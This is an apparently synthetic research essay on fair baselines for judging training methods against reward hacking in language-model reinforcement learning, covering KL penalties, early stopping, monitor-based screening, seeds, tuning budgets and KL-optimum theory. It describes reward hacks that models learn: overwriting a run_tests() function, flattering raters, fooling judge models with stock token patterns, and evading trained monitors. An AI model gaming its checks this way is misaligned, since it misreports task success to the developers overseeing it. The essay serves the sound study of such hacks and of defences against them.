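# Simple baselines for testing training methods against reward hacking

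## Reward hacking and the case for plain baselines

Reward hacking means earning a high training score without doing the task that the score's designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, for conversation, mathematics and programming. For example, a coding model can learn to replace the tests it is supposed to pass, and a chat model can learn to agree with its raters to get better ratings.

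Researchers claim that many training methods prevent this. Showing that one of them beats unprotected training is only weak evidence for the claim, because several older, simpler measures may also beat unprotected training. Developers can keep the model close to where it started, stop training sooner, combine several scorers, discard suspicious episodes or collect more data. A new method's added complexity is justified if it beats these measures when they are tuned just as carefully. Machine vision researchers had the same argument a few years ago, and many specialized algorithms fared poorly.

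### How a language model earns its reward

In one step of training, the training program draws a prompt from a dataset and the model writes several responses to it. A scoring function gives each complete response a single score. The optimizer then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this is far from classical reinforcement learning, because in the standard set-up the model's response does not determine the next prompt and the score applies to the whole response rather than to each word.

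That number is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want, such as a correct program or an honest answer, and they usually cannot measure it on every response. The two can differ, as in a coding environment from *SimHack* (2026), a study of when hacking sets in, where the proxy reward is r = 0.5·C + 3·P. C is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if the code passes either the full test suite, typically dozens of cases, or a weaker check that the environment leaves open. A correct solution earns 3.5, and so does a wrong one that compiles and passes only the weaker check.

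Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a hard problem. Fifteen compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, and one hacks the weaker check and earns 3.5. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the average of its group, here about 0.69. The hack scores 2.81 above that average, so the update makes similar responses more likely. It would have reinforced a correct solution by the same amount. On problems that the model can rarely solve, the hack may be the only response that training ever reinforces.

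The form a reward hack takes depends on where the proxy reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Its training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for later ones, used about 33,000 prompts for this stage, by Lambert's account. The reward model then scores responses that no person has rated, and it carries over any bias in the comparisons. If raters favoured supportive answers over accurate ones, the reward model gives flattery higher scores. Lambert reproduces a chatbot reply that calls a user's claim to be God "incredibly powerful".

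Rewards from tests don't require a model of human taste, but they do require test code that the response can't change. *Steering RL Training*, a research post from a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, introduced an environment in which a function named run_tests() holds all the test cases. The prompt mentions that name in passing. When the loophole is open, a response can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the original and checks little or nothing. The post describes this as close to mistakes that people really make when they build coding environments. If the test code loads before the model's code runs, the model's code can overwrite it. SimHack uses the same exploit and adds a milder one, in which the weaker check runs only the worked examples in the problem statement.

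A judge model is a language model that reads a response, often next to a reference answer, and returns a verdict that the training program turns into a reward of 1 or 0. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) collected short patterns that contribute nothing to solving a problem and submitted them as whole answers. A wide range of judges accepted them, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and models trained specifically for judging. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may reject these particular strings. But if a judge has any weakness of this kind, a model trained with it can get full reward without solving the problem.

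### The precedent from domain generalization

Domain generalization means training a classifier on several kinds of data so that it works on a kind it has never seen. In one standard test, the classifier trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then labels sketches. The obvious approach is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training examples and minimizes the average loss, with no special mechanism. For a decade, researchers published algorithms that they claimed did better than ERM, each tested with its own choice of datasets, network and tuning practice.

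Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested the claims under a single procedure. Their testbed, DomainBed, covered seven datasets and fourteen algorithms, including ERM. Every algorithm got the same random search over 20 hyperparameter settings and the same three rules for choosing the final model. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total, and found that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

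Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's table does not quite support that claim. CORAL, a method that aligns feature statistics across domains, led ERM by 0.9 points under one selection rule and 0.5 under another, but by 1.8 (65.0 against 63.2) when they chose models by leaving out one training domain at a time. No other algorithm led ERM by more than one point under any rule, and they report that none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. The finding holds in a slightly weaker form, in which one of the thirteen competitors may have had a small but real advantage.

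ERM did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it on a larger network than some earlier papers had used. They measured the gain from this change at 3.7 points, which is more than any algorithm in the study gained over ERM. They say their result does not refute the earlier work, since better implementations of the rival methods might still outperform ERM. They also note that most of the rival methods reduce to ERM when a coefficient is set to zero. Such a method should at least tie with ERM after a good hyperparameter search, so if it loses, the search is probably at fault.

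In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) improved the baseline itself by keeping the plain objective and tuning things that DomainBed had left fixed. They trained until accuracy on validation data stopped improving, then retrained on all the data, including the validation set. They also averaged the network's weights over the course of training and started from better pretrained weights. Average accuracy on five of the DomainBed datasets rose from 64.2 to 68.9 percent, past the 68.1 of the best specialized method in their comparison. The better starting weights explain part of that gain, since ERM++ scored 67.6 without them, slightly below the best specialized method. On a larger vision transformer, accuracy rose from 61.1 to 78.6, but much of that gain also came from the starting weights, because the transformer reached only 65.3 when it started from ordinary ImageNet weights.

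DIWA is a compute-intensive method that trains a varied set of networks and averages their weights. In their table, it improves accuracy by 3.8 points over the older ERM baseline (68.0 against 64.2), but by only 0.4 points when added to ERM++. Some overlap was expected because DIWA and ERM++ both average weights. Still, better ordinary training could have produced most of the gain that had seemed to come from DIWA.

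The pattern has held up outside image classification. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared specialized training objectives on motion-sensor data and found none significantly better than ERM. ERM++ came closest, but its mean gain of 0.8 points was not significant. The DomainBed result also led to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which ran a similar check on models that combine several types of input.

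Plain training does not always win, however. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) acknowledges that pooled ERM is hard to beat in practice, but proves it suboptimal when the relation between inputs and labels changes across domains. In that setting, a predictor that knows which domain an example came from can do strictly better, because it has information that pooled ERM discards. The same issue of unequal information arises more sharply with reward hacking.

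### Where the analogy breaks

Plain training cannot serve as the kind of baseline for reward hacking that ERM was in DomainBed. ERM is a sensible attempt at domain generalization, but plain reinforcement learning against a flawed proxy reward maximizes the proxy, and so finds an exploit if one is within reach. Beating plain training therefore shows that a method has some effect, but not that the method is needed.

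The nearest equivalent of tuned ERM is the machinery that developers already have, with its strength properly set. Most of them already use a KL penalty, which ties the model to the reference model, the version from before reinforcement learning began. Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularization in human-feedback training as of 2026. The training objective becomes

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

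where x is a prompt, y a response, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, that response contributes about 2.3 to the average, and β sets how much reward the drift costs. A paper whose baseline has a KL penalty at some default β has not tested this baseline in the sense that DomainBed tested ERM.

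Some of the training choices that Teterwak and colleagues tuned have counterparts among baselines against reward hacking. Training length corresponds to early stopping, retraining on the full data corresponds to collecting more data, and weight averaging keeps a network closer to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. However, ERM++ gained from training longer because the older baseline had stopped before it converged, whereas early stopping against reward hacking means deliberately giving up further proxy reward.

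Scoring is also harder. DomainBed ranked methods by a single number, accuracy on the unseen domain. A method against reward hacking has to be scored on both its hack rate and its performance on the intended task, because a low hack rate alone is trivial to achieve. If β is large enough, the model never moves away from the reference model, so it hacks as rarely as it did before training but learns nothing.

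### Five baselines and a companion

A new method should have to beat these simple baselines. The last column matters because the baselines, unlike ERM and most of its rivals, do not all use the same information.

| Baseline | What it changes | Main setting | Extra information it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned KL penalty | The reward, which falls as the model drifts from the reference model | The weight β | The reference model's probability for each response |
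| Early stopping | Which checkpoint the developers keep | The stopping point, in training steps or KL divergence | An estimate of the true reward during the run |
| Reward-model ensemble | The scorer: several reward models replace one | How strongly disagreement lowers the score | Further reward models, from other random seeds or other data |
| Screening | The update, which leaves out flagged episodes | The monitor's threshold for a flag | A monitor that detects suspected hacks |
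| Flag penalty (companion to screening) | The reward of flagged episodes | The size of the penalty | The same monitor |
| More training data | The reward model, which developers refit on more comparisons | The number of added comparisons | New preference labels |

The table slightly understates what the KL penalty requires. Running it takes only the reference model, but choosing β well requires some access to the true reward, as does choosing any other setting in the settings column.

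The choice of baselines depends on the kind of reward. A KL penalty and early stopping work with any scorer. Ensembles and extra preference data suit learned reward models, where the flaw is an estimation error that more models or labels might expose. A test suite that the response can overwrite has a different flaw, and adding test cases doesn't fix it because the response can replace the function that runs them. The relevant baselines in that setting are a KL penalty, early stopping, and methods that use a monitor.

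Screening and the flag penalty need the same monitor but treat flagged responses differently. If the monitor flags the hack in the earlier group of 16 responses, screening drops it. The remaining fifteen failures all scored 0.5, so they provide no learning signal. A flag penalty keeps the hack in the group and might cut its reward from 3.5 to 0. The group average would then fall to about 0.47, above the hack's reward, so the update would make the hack less likely. Screening does less harm when the monitor flags an honest solution by mistake, because it only discards the solution, while a penalty trains the model away from it.

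In the test-overwriting environment of Steering RL Training, with a monitor that never erred, the hack rate was 0.9 percent of responses with screening and about zero with the penalty. The gap is small, but both methods used the same monitor, so the difference comes only from how they treated flagged episodes. If a paper proposes a new use of a monitor and compares it only with screening, readers can't tell whether a simple penalty would have worked as well. Once the monitor exists, adding that comparison takes little more than another training run.

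In this literature, "filtering" can also mean removing hacking examples from the supervised data that a model imitates before reinforcement learning begins, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) does. This requires only one round of offline checking. The flag penalty in the same study needs a detector throughout training, but a simple file comparison is enough because hacking in that environment requires editing a file. Screening, as the table uses the term, happens inside the reinforcement learning loop, so it also needs a monitor throughout training.

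### The two reference runs

Any such comparison also needs two training runs with no countermeasure, using the same model and problems, one with the exploit available and one with it removed. Steering RL Training reports both for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, over 200 training steps on programming problems. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of responses. With the exploit available, it found the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards it hacked in about 79 percent of its responses to the evaluation problems. In another 14 percent, it gave a correct solution but also overwrote the test function. With the exploit removed, the hack rate stayed near zero.

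The run with the exploit available shows that the model learns to hack without an intervention. If its hack rate had ended at only 2 percent, a method that also ended at 2 percent would have given no evidence that it prevents hacking. The run without the exploit shows how much the model learns about programming when it cannot cheat, which sets the standard for coding accuracy. The post therefore counts an intervention as successful if its hack rate is not significantly higher than that of the exploit-free run and its coding accuracy is not significantly lower.

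Both screening and the penalty exceeded that standard when given the perfect monitor, producing better coding accuracy than the run with the loophole closed. The post offers guesses as to why, such as a related bad habit surviving even without the loophole, but does not establish the cause. Matching the run with the loophole closed is a reasonable requirement, but it does not prove that a method has lost nothing.

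An experimenter can only close a loophole that someone has already found. Closing one is easy in a constructed environment, even one that doesn't involve code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses a test-overwriting environment and a medical conversation environment in which part of the reward is for sycophancy, and an experimenter can remove that part of the reward. The errors in a reward model fitted to real human preferences can't be removed this way, because nobody has a list of them. The closest substitute is to train directly on a gold reward, a stronger scorer that stands in for the true reward, but this is possible only where the experimenters have simulated the human judges.

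## What a fair comparison requires

Researchers who claim to beat a simple baseline may have run it at one arbitrary strength, with too few seeds (repeat runs that differ only in their random choices), or without information they gave their own method. Any of these faults can make the new method look better when it isn't. A reader can find most of them by asking six questions.

| Question | What a good answer looks like | What a bad answer leaves open |
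|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers run the baseline at all? | Results for at least one simple measure that suits the kind of reward | The simple measure may do just as well |
| Did they search its strength as widely as the new method's? | The same number of settings on each side | The lead may come from the search |
| Did the same signal choose the checkpoints? | One selection rule for every method | One side may have stopped at its peak and the other after its collapse |
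| Did both sides have the same access to the true reward or a monitor? | The same information, used the same number of times | The lead may come from the extra information |
| Were there enough seeds? | At least four runs per side if each run either hacks or does not, and preferably more | The lead may be luck |
| Did they test a held-out exploit? | An exploit type that played no part in developing the method | The method may work only on exploits its designers knew about |

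### Matched tuning and matched configuration

Matched configuration means running every method with the same fixed settings, such as one learning rate and one β. Matched tuning means giving every method the same search budget, selection rule and access to the true reward, though the chosen settings may be quite different.

Researchers sometimes consider a comparison fair if every method uses the same settings. *ODIN* (2024) introduces a reward model that separates response length from quality, and compares it in one experiment with a simple penalty on length. Because compute was limited, the length penalty got fewer runs, and the other methods used the same reinforcement learning settings as those runs "for fair comparisons". But the same settings may not suit each method equally well.

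Research on optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, suggests how much tuning can matter. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) separately tuned eleven optimizers for training language models. Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW, the standard choice, worked best at about 0.1, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, although several earlier papers had claimed twofold speedups.

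When reward hacking is possible, using the same KL penalty coefficient β for both methods can favour either one. Suppose the new method restrains the model in some other way and so works best with a weak KL penalty. If the researchers set β low for both methods, the baseline model has little to restrain it and hacks the reward. If they use the higher β that suits the baseline, the model trained with the new method is restrained twice and learns too little.

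The same β can also mean different things in different methods. Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimal model, so a β of 0.1 is twice as strict for a method that halves every reward. Some methods also replace the reference model with the current model at intervals. In theory, each stage multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so after k stages the factor is proportional to exp(kr/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore concludes that k stages at strength β should have the same optimum as a single stage at β/k. With five stages, a stated β of 0.1 would amount to 0.02. In the paper's experiments, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher when the reference model was replaced, apparently because of the path training took,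 so even converting β correctly would not have made the two runs equivalent.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparable mix-up in automated machine learning, where three systems received the same nominal time budget. Two treated it as a hard limit on running time, but the paper's own system used it only as a check within its loop. Reporting each system's actual running time was enough to expose the problem. For a KL penalty, researchers can likewise report how far each trained model moved from the reference model, as well as the β they set.

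### What an unequal search is worth

Suppose neither the method nor its settings affect the score, and noise alone makes scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try 20 settings of the new method, report the best, and run the baseline once, the new method will lead by about 3.7 points on average. This is because the best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. More generally, if F(v) is the chance that one run scores v or less, the chance that all n runs do so is F(v)ⁿ. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) gives the expected best score as the mean of that distribution, ∫ v dFⁿ(v).

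The expected lead falls to about 1.4 points if the baseline gets five settings, and to zero if it gets 20. Researchers can also remove the bias by retraining with the winning setting on new seeds and scoring the result on new problems, because the luck that made the setting win does not carry over.

Some hyperparameter settings are better than others, so a longer search also finds real improvements, which can change which method wins. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random trials each of a logistic regression and a convolutional neural network for text classification. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network was better after that. Each ranking is correct for its budget, so readers can't tell which one a paper is reporting unless it states the budget. None of the 50 conference papers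 that Dodge and colleagues sampled reported every detail they recommended.

The largest recent test of how tuning affects comparisons between algorithms comes from offline policy learning, in which a program learns to act from recorded behaviour. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten algorithms, most with about 200 trials per dataset. On the datasets where they could compare against published settings, tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms. They recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, that many trials found most of the available improvement in score, but the ranking took longer to settle, so a short search may still rank algorithms wrongly. The tasks were all in robotics and game-playing, so the recommended number of trials may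 not carry over to language models.

Even giving each method the same number of trials tends to favor the simpler one. A KL penalty has one main setting, and six values of β that increase by factors of three cover a range of more than 200 to 1. A method with three interacting settings needs far more runs for the same coverage. This bias seems reasonable, since anyone who adopts the more complicated method will have to tune it too.

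### How many seeds

In some environments, a training run ends up hacking either almost always or almost never, so each run contributes roughly one yes-or-no result. Suppose all three unprotected runs hack and none of the three runs with the new method do. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the method had no effect. Three hacking runs can be distributed among six in 20 ways, and two of those put all three on the same side, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. No other split would give a lower p-value, so three seeds per side cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on this outcome.

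Four seeds per side are the fewest that can reach significance at the 0.05 level, and only if every run on one side hacks and none on the other does, which gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. With one exception, such as four hacking runs out of four against one out of four, the p-value rises to 0.14. Five seeds per side leave room for a single exception, with a p-value of 0.048. Experiments this small will still often miss a real effect. If unprotected runs hack 80 percent of the time and protected runs 20 percent, four seeds per side will detect the difference in only about 17 percent of experiments, and ten seeds per side in about 64 percent.

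Scoring more responses from one trained model, even ten thousand, gives a more precise hack rate for that model but almost no information about what another seed would have produced. *Winning by Peeking* makes the related point that a small p-value doesn't show that the researchers measured the right thing. Its own flawed comparison had extremely small p-values.

Runs can vary widely even when they are not all-or-nothing. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small transformer on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepts certain wrong answers. They measured the share of rewarded responses, rather than of all responses, that were wrong. This share averaged about 0.13 before training. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, ten runs that differed only in their seed gave very different results. Five ended between 0.02 and 0.08,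 four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56. A researcher who ran only three of these seeds could get an average anywhere from 0.05 to 0.33, so the same training could appear to cut hacking by more than half or to more than double it.

When the number of runs is limited, trying more settings leaves fewer seeds for each. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more across settings than across seeds in 92 percent of their combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83 percent after they removed outlying settings. Running more seeds at one badly chosen β only measures a weak baseline more precisely. Among the best quarter of settings, however, scores varied about as much across seeds as across settings. These results suggest trying many settings with one seed each, then using the remaining runs to repeat the best one with more seeds.

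### Who may see the true reward

A search over settings needs a metric for choosing the best one, and the most convenient metric is the proxy reward, which the model learns to exploit. Choosing the penalty weight β by proxy reward alone pushes β toward zero, because a weaker penalty leaves training freer to raise that reward. The tuned baseline would then have almost no penalty.

Choosing a method's settings with the true reward shows what the method could do with ideal tuning, while choosing them with the proxy reward alone shows what a practitioner would get without better information. Both results are useful, but comparing one method's ideal result with another's practical one is not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give the same warning about results selected with data from the test domain, and they argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its own settings is incomplete. By that standard,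 a method against reward hacking is incomplete if it works only when someone picks its strength by looking at the true reward.

Li and colleagues selected a learning rate without using the true reward. They chose the smallest rate whose final proxy reward came within 0.001 of the best. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, three learning rates met this criterion. At the smallest rate, 0.001, the hacking share rose by an average of 0.03 during training. At 0.003, it rose by 0.60. The proxy reward was practically the same at both rates, so only the rule of choosing the smallest kept them from selecting the rate with far more hacking.

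Other signals can be used to choose settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) detects reward hacking with a statistical outlier score and chooses its method's settings by that score. It reports that outlier scores rise sharply late in training when the setting that controls compression in its reward model falls below 0.1. This is a legitimate use of a detector, but a fair comparison should use the same score to choose the baseline's β. A small sample of human checks would also work. With 200 checked responses per setting, a hack rate of 5 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is precise enough to rule out bad settings.

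The number of times a researcher checks the true reward also matters, especially for early stopping. Checking it at ten checkpoints in each of 20 runs gives 200 chances to find a good result, compared with 20 when it is checked only at the end of each run. In their test of selection with test-domain data, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one check per setting, which ruled out early stopping. Early stopping is one of the main baselines against reward hacking, so here it makes more sense to allow it and select checkpoints in the same way for every method.

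The choice of checkpoint can decide the result. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the true reward under ordinary reinforcement learning peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero by the second epoch, or pass through the training data. This baseline therefore scores zero if it is compared at the end of training, but about 0.5 if it is allowed to stop early. Comparing every method at an early checkpoint is also misleading, because a method that only delays hacking looks like one that prevents it. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers changed late in training as the learning rate fell, so they compared them only at the end.

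If the new method uses a monitor, the fair baseline is screening or a flag penalty with that same monitor, not a KL penalty alone. Researchers should also measure the final hack rate with a different check from the one they trained against. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. If the training monitor also does the final scoring, a model that has learned to evade it will appear to have stopped hacking.

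### Hack rate against task performance

A low hack rate alone proves little, because an untrained model has one too. In *Countdown-Code*, every intervention kept the hack rate below 20 percent, but only a flag penalty and filtering hacks out of the supervised data preserved performance on the real task.

Reporting both hack rate and accuracy is better than reporting only one, but one setting per method is often still not enough. Suppose a new method has a 2 percent hack rate and 20 percent accuracy, and a KL baseline has a 10 percent hack rate and 26 percent accuracy. Neither is better on both measures, so choosing between them requires more runs of the baseline with a larger β. If those runs bring its hack rate down to 2 percent, the baseline is better if its accuracy is still 22 percent, and worse if its accuracy has dropped to 16 percent.

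A fair comparison requires running each method from its weakest to its strongest useful setting and plotting hack rate against true task performance. A method is clearly better if it has higher performance at every hack rate. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how much hacking the developers will tolerate. The plot should also include the untrained model and the run with the exploit removed as reference points.

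ODIN uses this approach for one kind of hack, in which the model writes longer answers because the reward model scores them higher. It plots average response length against a win score, for which a judge compares each response with one from the model before reinforcement learning. It then compares the methods' Pareto fronts, which are the points where no other setting of the same method gives a higher score at the same or shorter length. Raising β shortened the responses but also lowered the win score, which a single value of β could not have shown. In the main comparison, the ordinary reward model got the larger search, including settings for reward clipping and a length penalty, and ODIN still came out ahead. The unequal search can't explain ODIN's lead, because the ordinary reward model had more chances to do well. A Pareto front consists of the best points from many runs, so it benefits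 from luck just as a single best score does.

The new method needs a full curve as well. *Directional Alignment* restricts training updates to a chosen number of trusted directions. Using one direction suppresses hacking most but leaves the model little room to improve, while using five or ten preserves more true reward but gives weaker protection. The same study uses gradient regularization, a remedy proposed in another paper, as a baseline, and finds that it delays hacking only slightly and ends with a true reward of zero. The two papers used different set-ups, so this result may reflect a real limit of gradient regularization or a poor choice of its strength. A curve for the baseline across strengths would help show which.

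Applying a baseline more strongly does not always reduce hacking. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a KL penalty lowered the hacking share by about 0.10. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Anyone who tested only that value would conclude that KL penalties are useless, although a smaller penalty might have done little harm.

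*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests also comparing which useful and which exploitative behaviours a model can reach as a method's budget grows. A method might look safe after 200 training steps only because the model has not yet found the exploit. Training for longer with both the method and the baseline would show whether the difference between them lasts.

### Held-out exploits

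A rule that flags any response redefining run_tests() will work very well where that is the only exploit, but it will not detect a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints memorized answers. To find out whether a method does more than block known exploits, researchers have to keep at least one type of exploit out of its development and test the method on it afterwards. New programming problems with the same loophole are a weaker test because the exploit is unchanged.

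EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed that makes such a split possible. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types, then tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 percent of the held-out exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25 percent and Qwen less than 5 percent. A protective method tested on the unprompted Qwen model would have almost nothing to prevent, so the held-out test needs its own run without the method.

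One held-out exploit is also a small sample. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 15 of their continuous-control datasets, the winner on the subset differed from the overall winner in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. A lead in one environment with one loophole is weaker evidence than a lead on 10 to 15 datasets.

### The cost of a full search

The obvious objection is that this is too expensive for frontier-scale models. Trying 20 settings once and then repeating the best with five new seeds takes 25 training runs per method, so comparing a method with a single baseline takes 50.

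Cost is much less of a problem at the scale of most published experiments. The benchmark built on the test-overwriting environment compared several interventions on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its computing and judge-model calls cost $7,909 in total, according to its funding page on Manifund. Adding a few values of β to a study of that size is affordable.

For larger models, researchers can do most of the search at small scale. Wen and colleagues tuned their optimizers thoroughly on models of up to about 500 million parameters, identified the settings whose best values changed with size, and extrapolated those settings to 1.2 billion. Where even this takes too much compute, researchers can at least report how many settings they tried for each method. Dodge and colleagues go further and plot the expected best score against the number of trials, which they calculate from the search's existing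 runs without extra training.

Results from small models may not hold at larger scale, however. The optimizers' advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew. With reward hacking, a small model may also never find an exploit that a larger one finds easily. A β chosen on a model that cannot hack is a poor guide to how much restraint a more capable model needs, so the search needs a small model that hacks when nothing prevents it.

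## What theory predicts for KL penalties and early stopping

Some results of a search over β follow from the training objective alone. If training found the best possible model for a given β, a short formula would give its hack rate in advance. Real training misses this optimum, and the resulting model sometimes hacks less than the formula predicts and sometimes far more.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

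Take a single prompt, and suppose the model can give each response y any probability π(y), as long as the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

A small increase in π(y) changes this sum at a rate of r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β. At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would still improve the objective. Setting the rates equal and solving for π gives

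π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z. *GARDO* (2025), a study of reward hacking in image generators, states the result:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

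If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the two responses keep their original odds at every β.

Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly 10 percent of the time, hacks 1 percent of the time and makes some other error 89 percent of the time. The checker gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and hacks, and 0 to everything else. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives about 22.9 percent correct answers and 2.3 percent hacks. At β = 0.1, it gives about 90.9 percent correct answers and 9.1 percent hacks. One in eleven rewarded responses is a hack at every β, the same as in the reference model.

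Between the reference model and β = 0.1, hacks rise ninefold as a share of all responses but don't rise as a share of rewarded responses, so whether the penalty has prevented hacking here depends on which share is used. A stricter penalty lowers the hack rate and accuracy in the same proportion, so tuning β only moves the model along a straight line on a plot of one against the other. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty bounds how much the model changes, but not the direction of the change.

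Ties are common when the reward comes from tests, as in SimHack's environment. Learned reward models rarely give exact ties, and small gaps matter a lot when β is small. If the hack scores 0.5 more than the correct answer, β = 0.1 multiplies the hack's odds relative to the correct answer by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and hacks at the optimum in both cases.

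| β | Correct, equal rewards | Hacks, equal rewards | Correct, hack scores 0.5 more | Hacks, hack scores 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 22.9 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 70.5 | 7.1 | 54.1 | 28.7 |
| 0.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 93.7 |

With the higher-scoring hack, accuracy peaks at about 54 percent near β = 0.29 and collapses as β decreases further. Hacks become more common than correct answers once β falls below about 0.22, where exp(0.5/β) exceeds ten and so outweighs the hack being ten times rarer.

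The same formula shows why changing the reward can do something that changing β can't. If a monitor lowers the hack's reward to 0.5 below the correct answer's, the hack's odds relative to the correct answer fall by a factor of 148 at β = 0.1.

### Why training departs from the optimum

The formula assumes the model can set its probabilities separately for each prompt. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and training adjusts those weights in small steps, often with little or no KL penalty. Li and colleagues designed their multiplication task to measure how much these differences matter. It has 64 problems and only 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could calculate the probability of every response exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

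In their main experiment, the checker accepted each problem's correct answer and one particular wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared a wrong answer, from one to all 64. The checker made the same number of mistakes throughout. At the KL optimum, the hacking share (the proportion of rewarded responses that are wrong) would have stayed at its starting value of about 0.13.

When each problem had its own wrong answer, the hacking share fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 0.974. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the hacking share averaged 0.160 and accuracy was 0.840. That average hacking share comes from the ten widely varying runs in the previous section, so it is weak evidence that training increased hacking. The evidence is much stronger with other training algorithms. Under GRPO, the hacking share rose by 0.66 when all the problems shared a wrong answer. Under plain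 gradient descent, it ended at 1.000, so the model no longer gave any correct answers.

Training compares each response's reward with the average for its problem. Suppose the wrong answer is 37. The update makes 37 more likely on problems where the checker accepts it and less likely on problems where the checker rejects it. Because the weights are shared, each of these changes also affects the probability of 37 on the other problems. If the checker accepts 37 on only one of the 64 problems, the updates from the other 63 make it less likely, but if the checker accepts it on all 64, no update does.

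Li and colleagues derive a rough threshold for this effect. The wrong answer becomes more likely if the share of its probability on accepting problems, weighted by how strongly the problems influence one another, exceeds the model's current pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can become more likely early on and less likely later. The prediction had the right sign for 70 percent of the individual problems they checked, and they report that the effects it leaves out are about as large as the one it includes.

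To test whether shared weights were the cause, they gave each problem its own copy of the same transformer, starting from the same checkpoint. The hacking share then rose by only 0.002 each time the number of problems sharing a wrong answer doubled, compared with 0.021 for the shared model. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the separate copies reduced hacking and kept accuracy at 0.959.

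Even separate copies do not follow the formula exactly. If a model can adjust the probability of each response freely, plain policy-gradient training changes the log odds between two equally rewarded responses at a rate of (p₁ − p₂)(1 − J), where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities and J is the pass rate. In the earlier example, the rate is (0.10 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.11), or about 0.08, so the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the hack. The reverse would happen if the hack had been more common. With Adam, the optimizer used in most of these experiments, a rarer wrong answer can also overtake the correct one.

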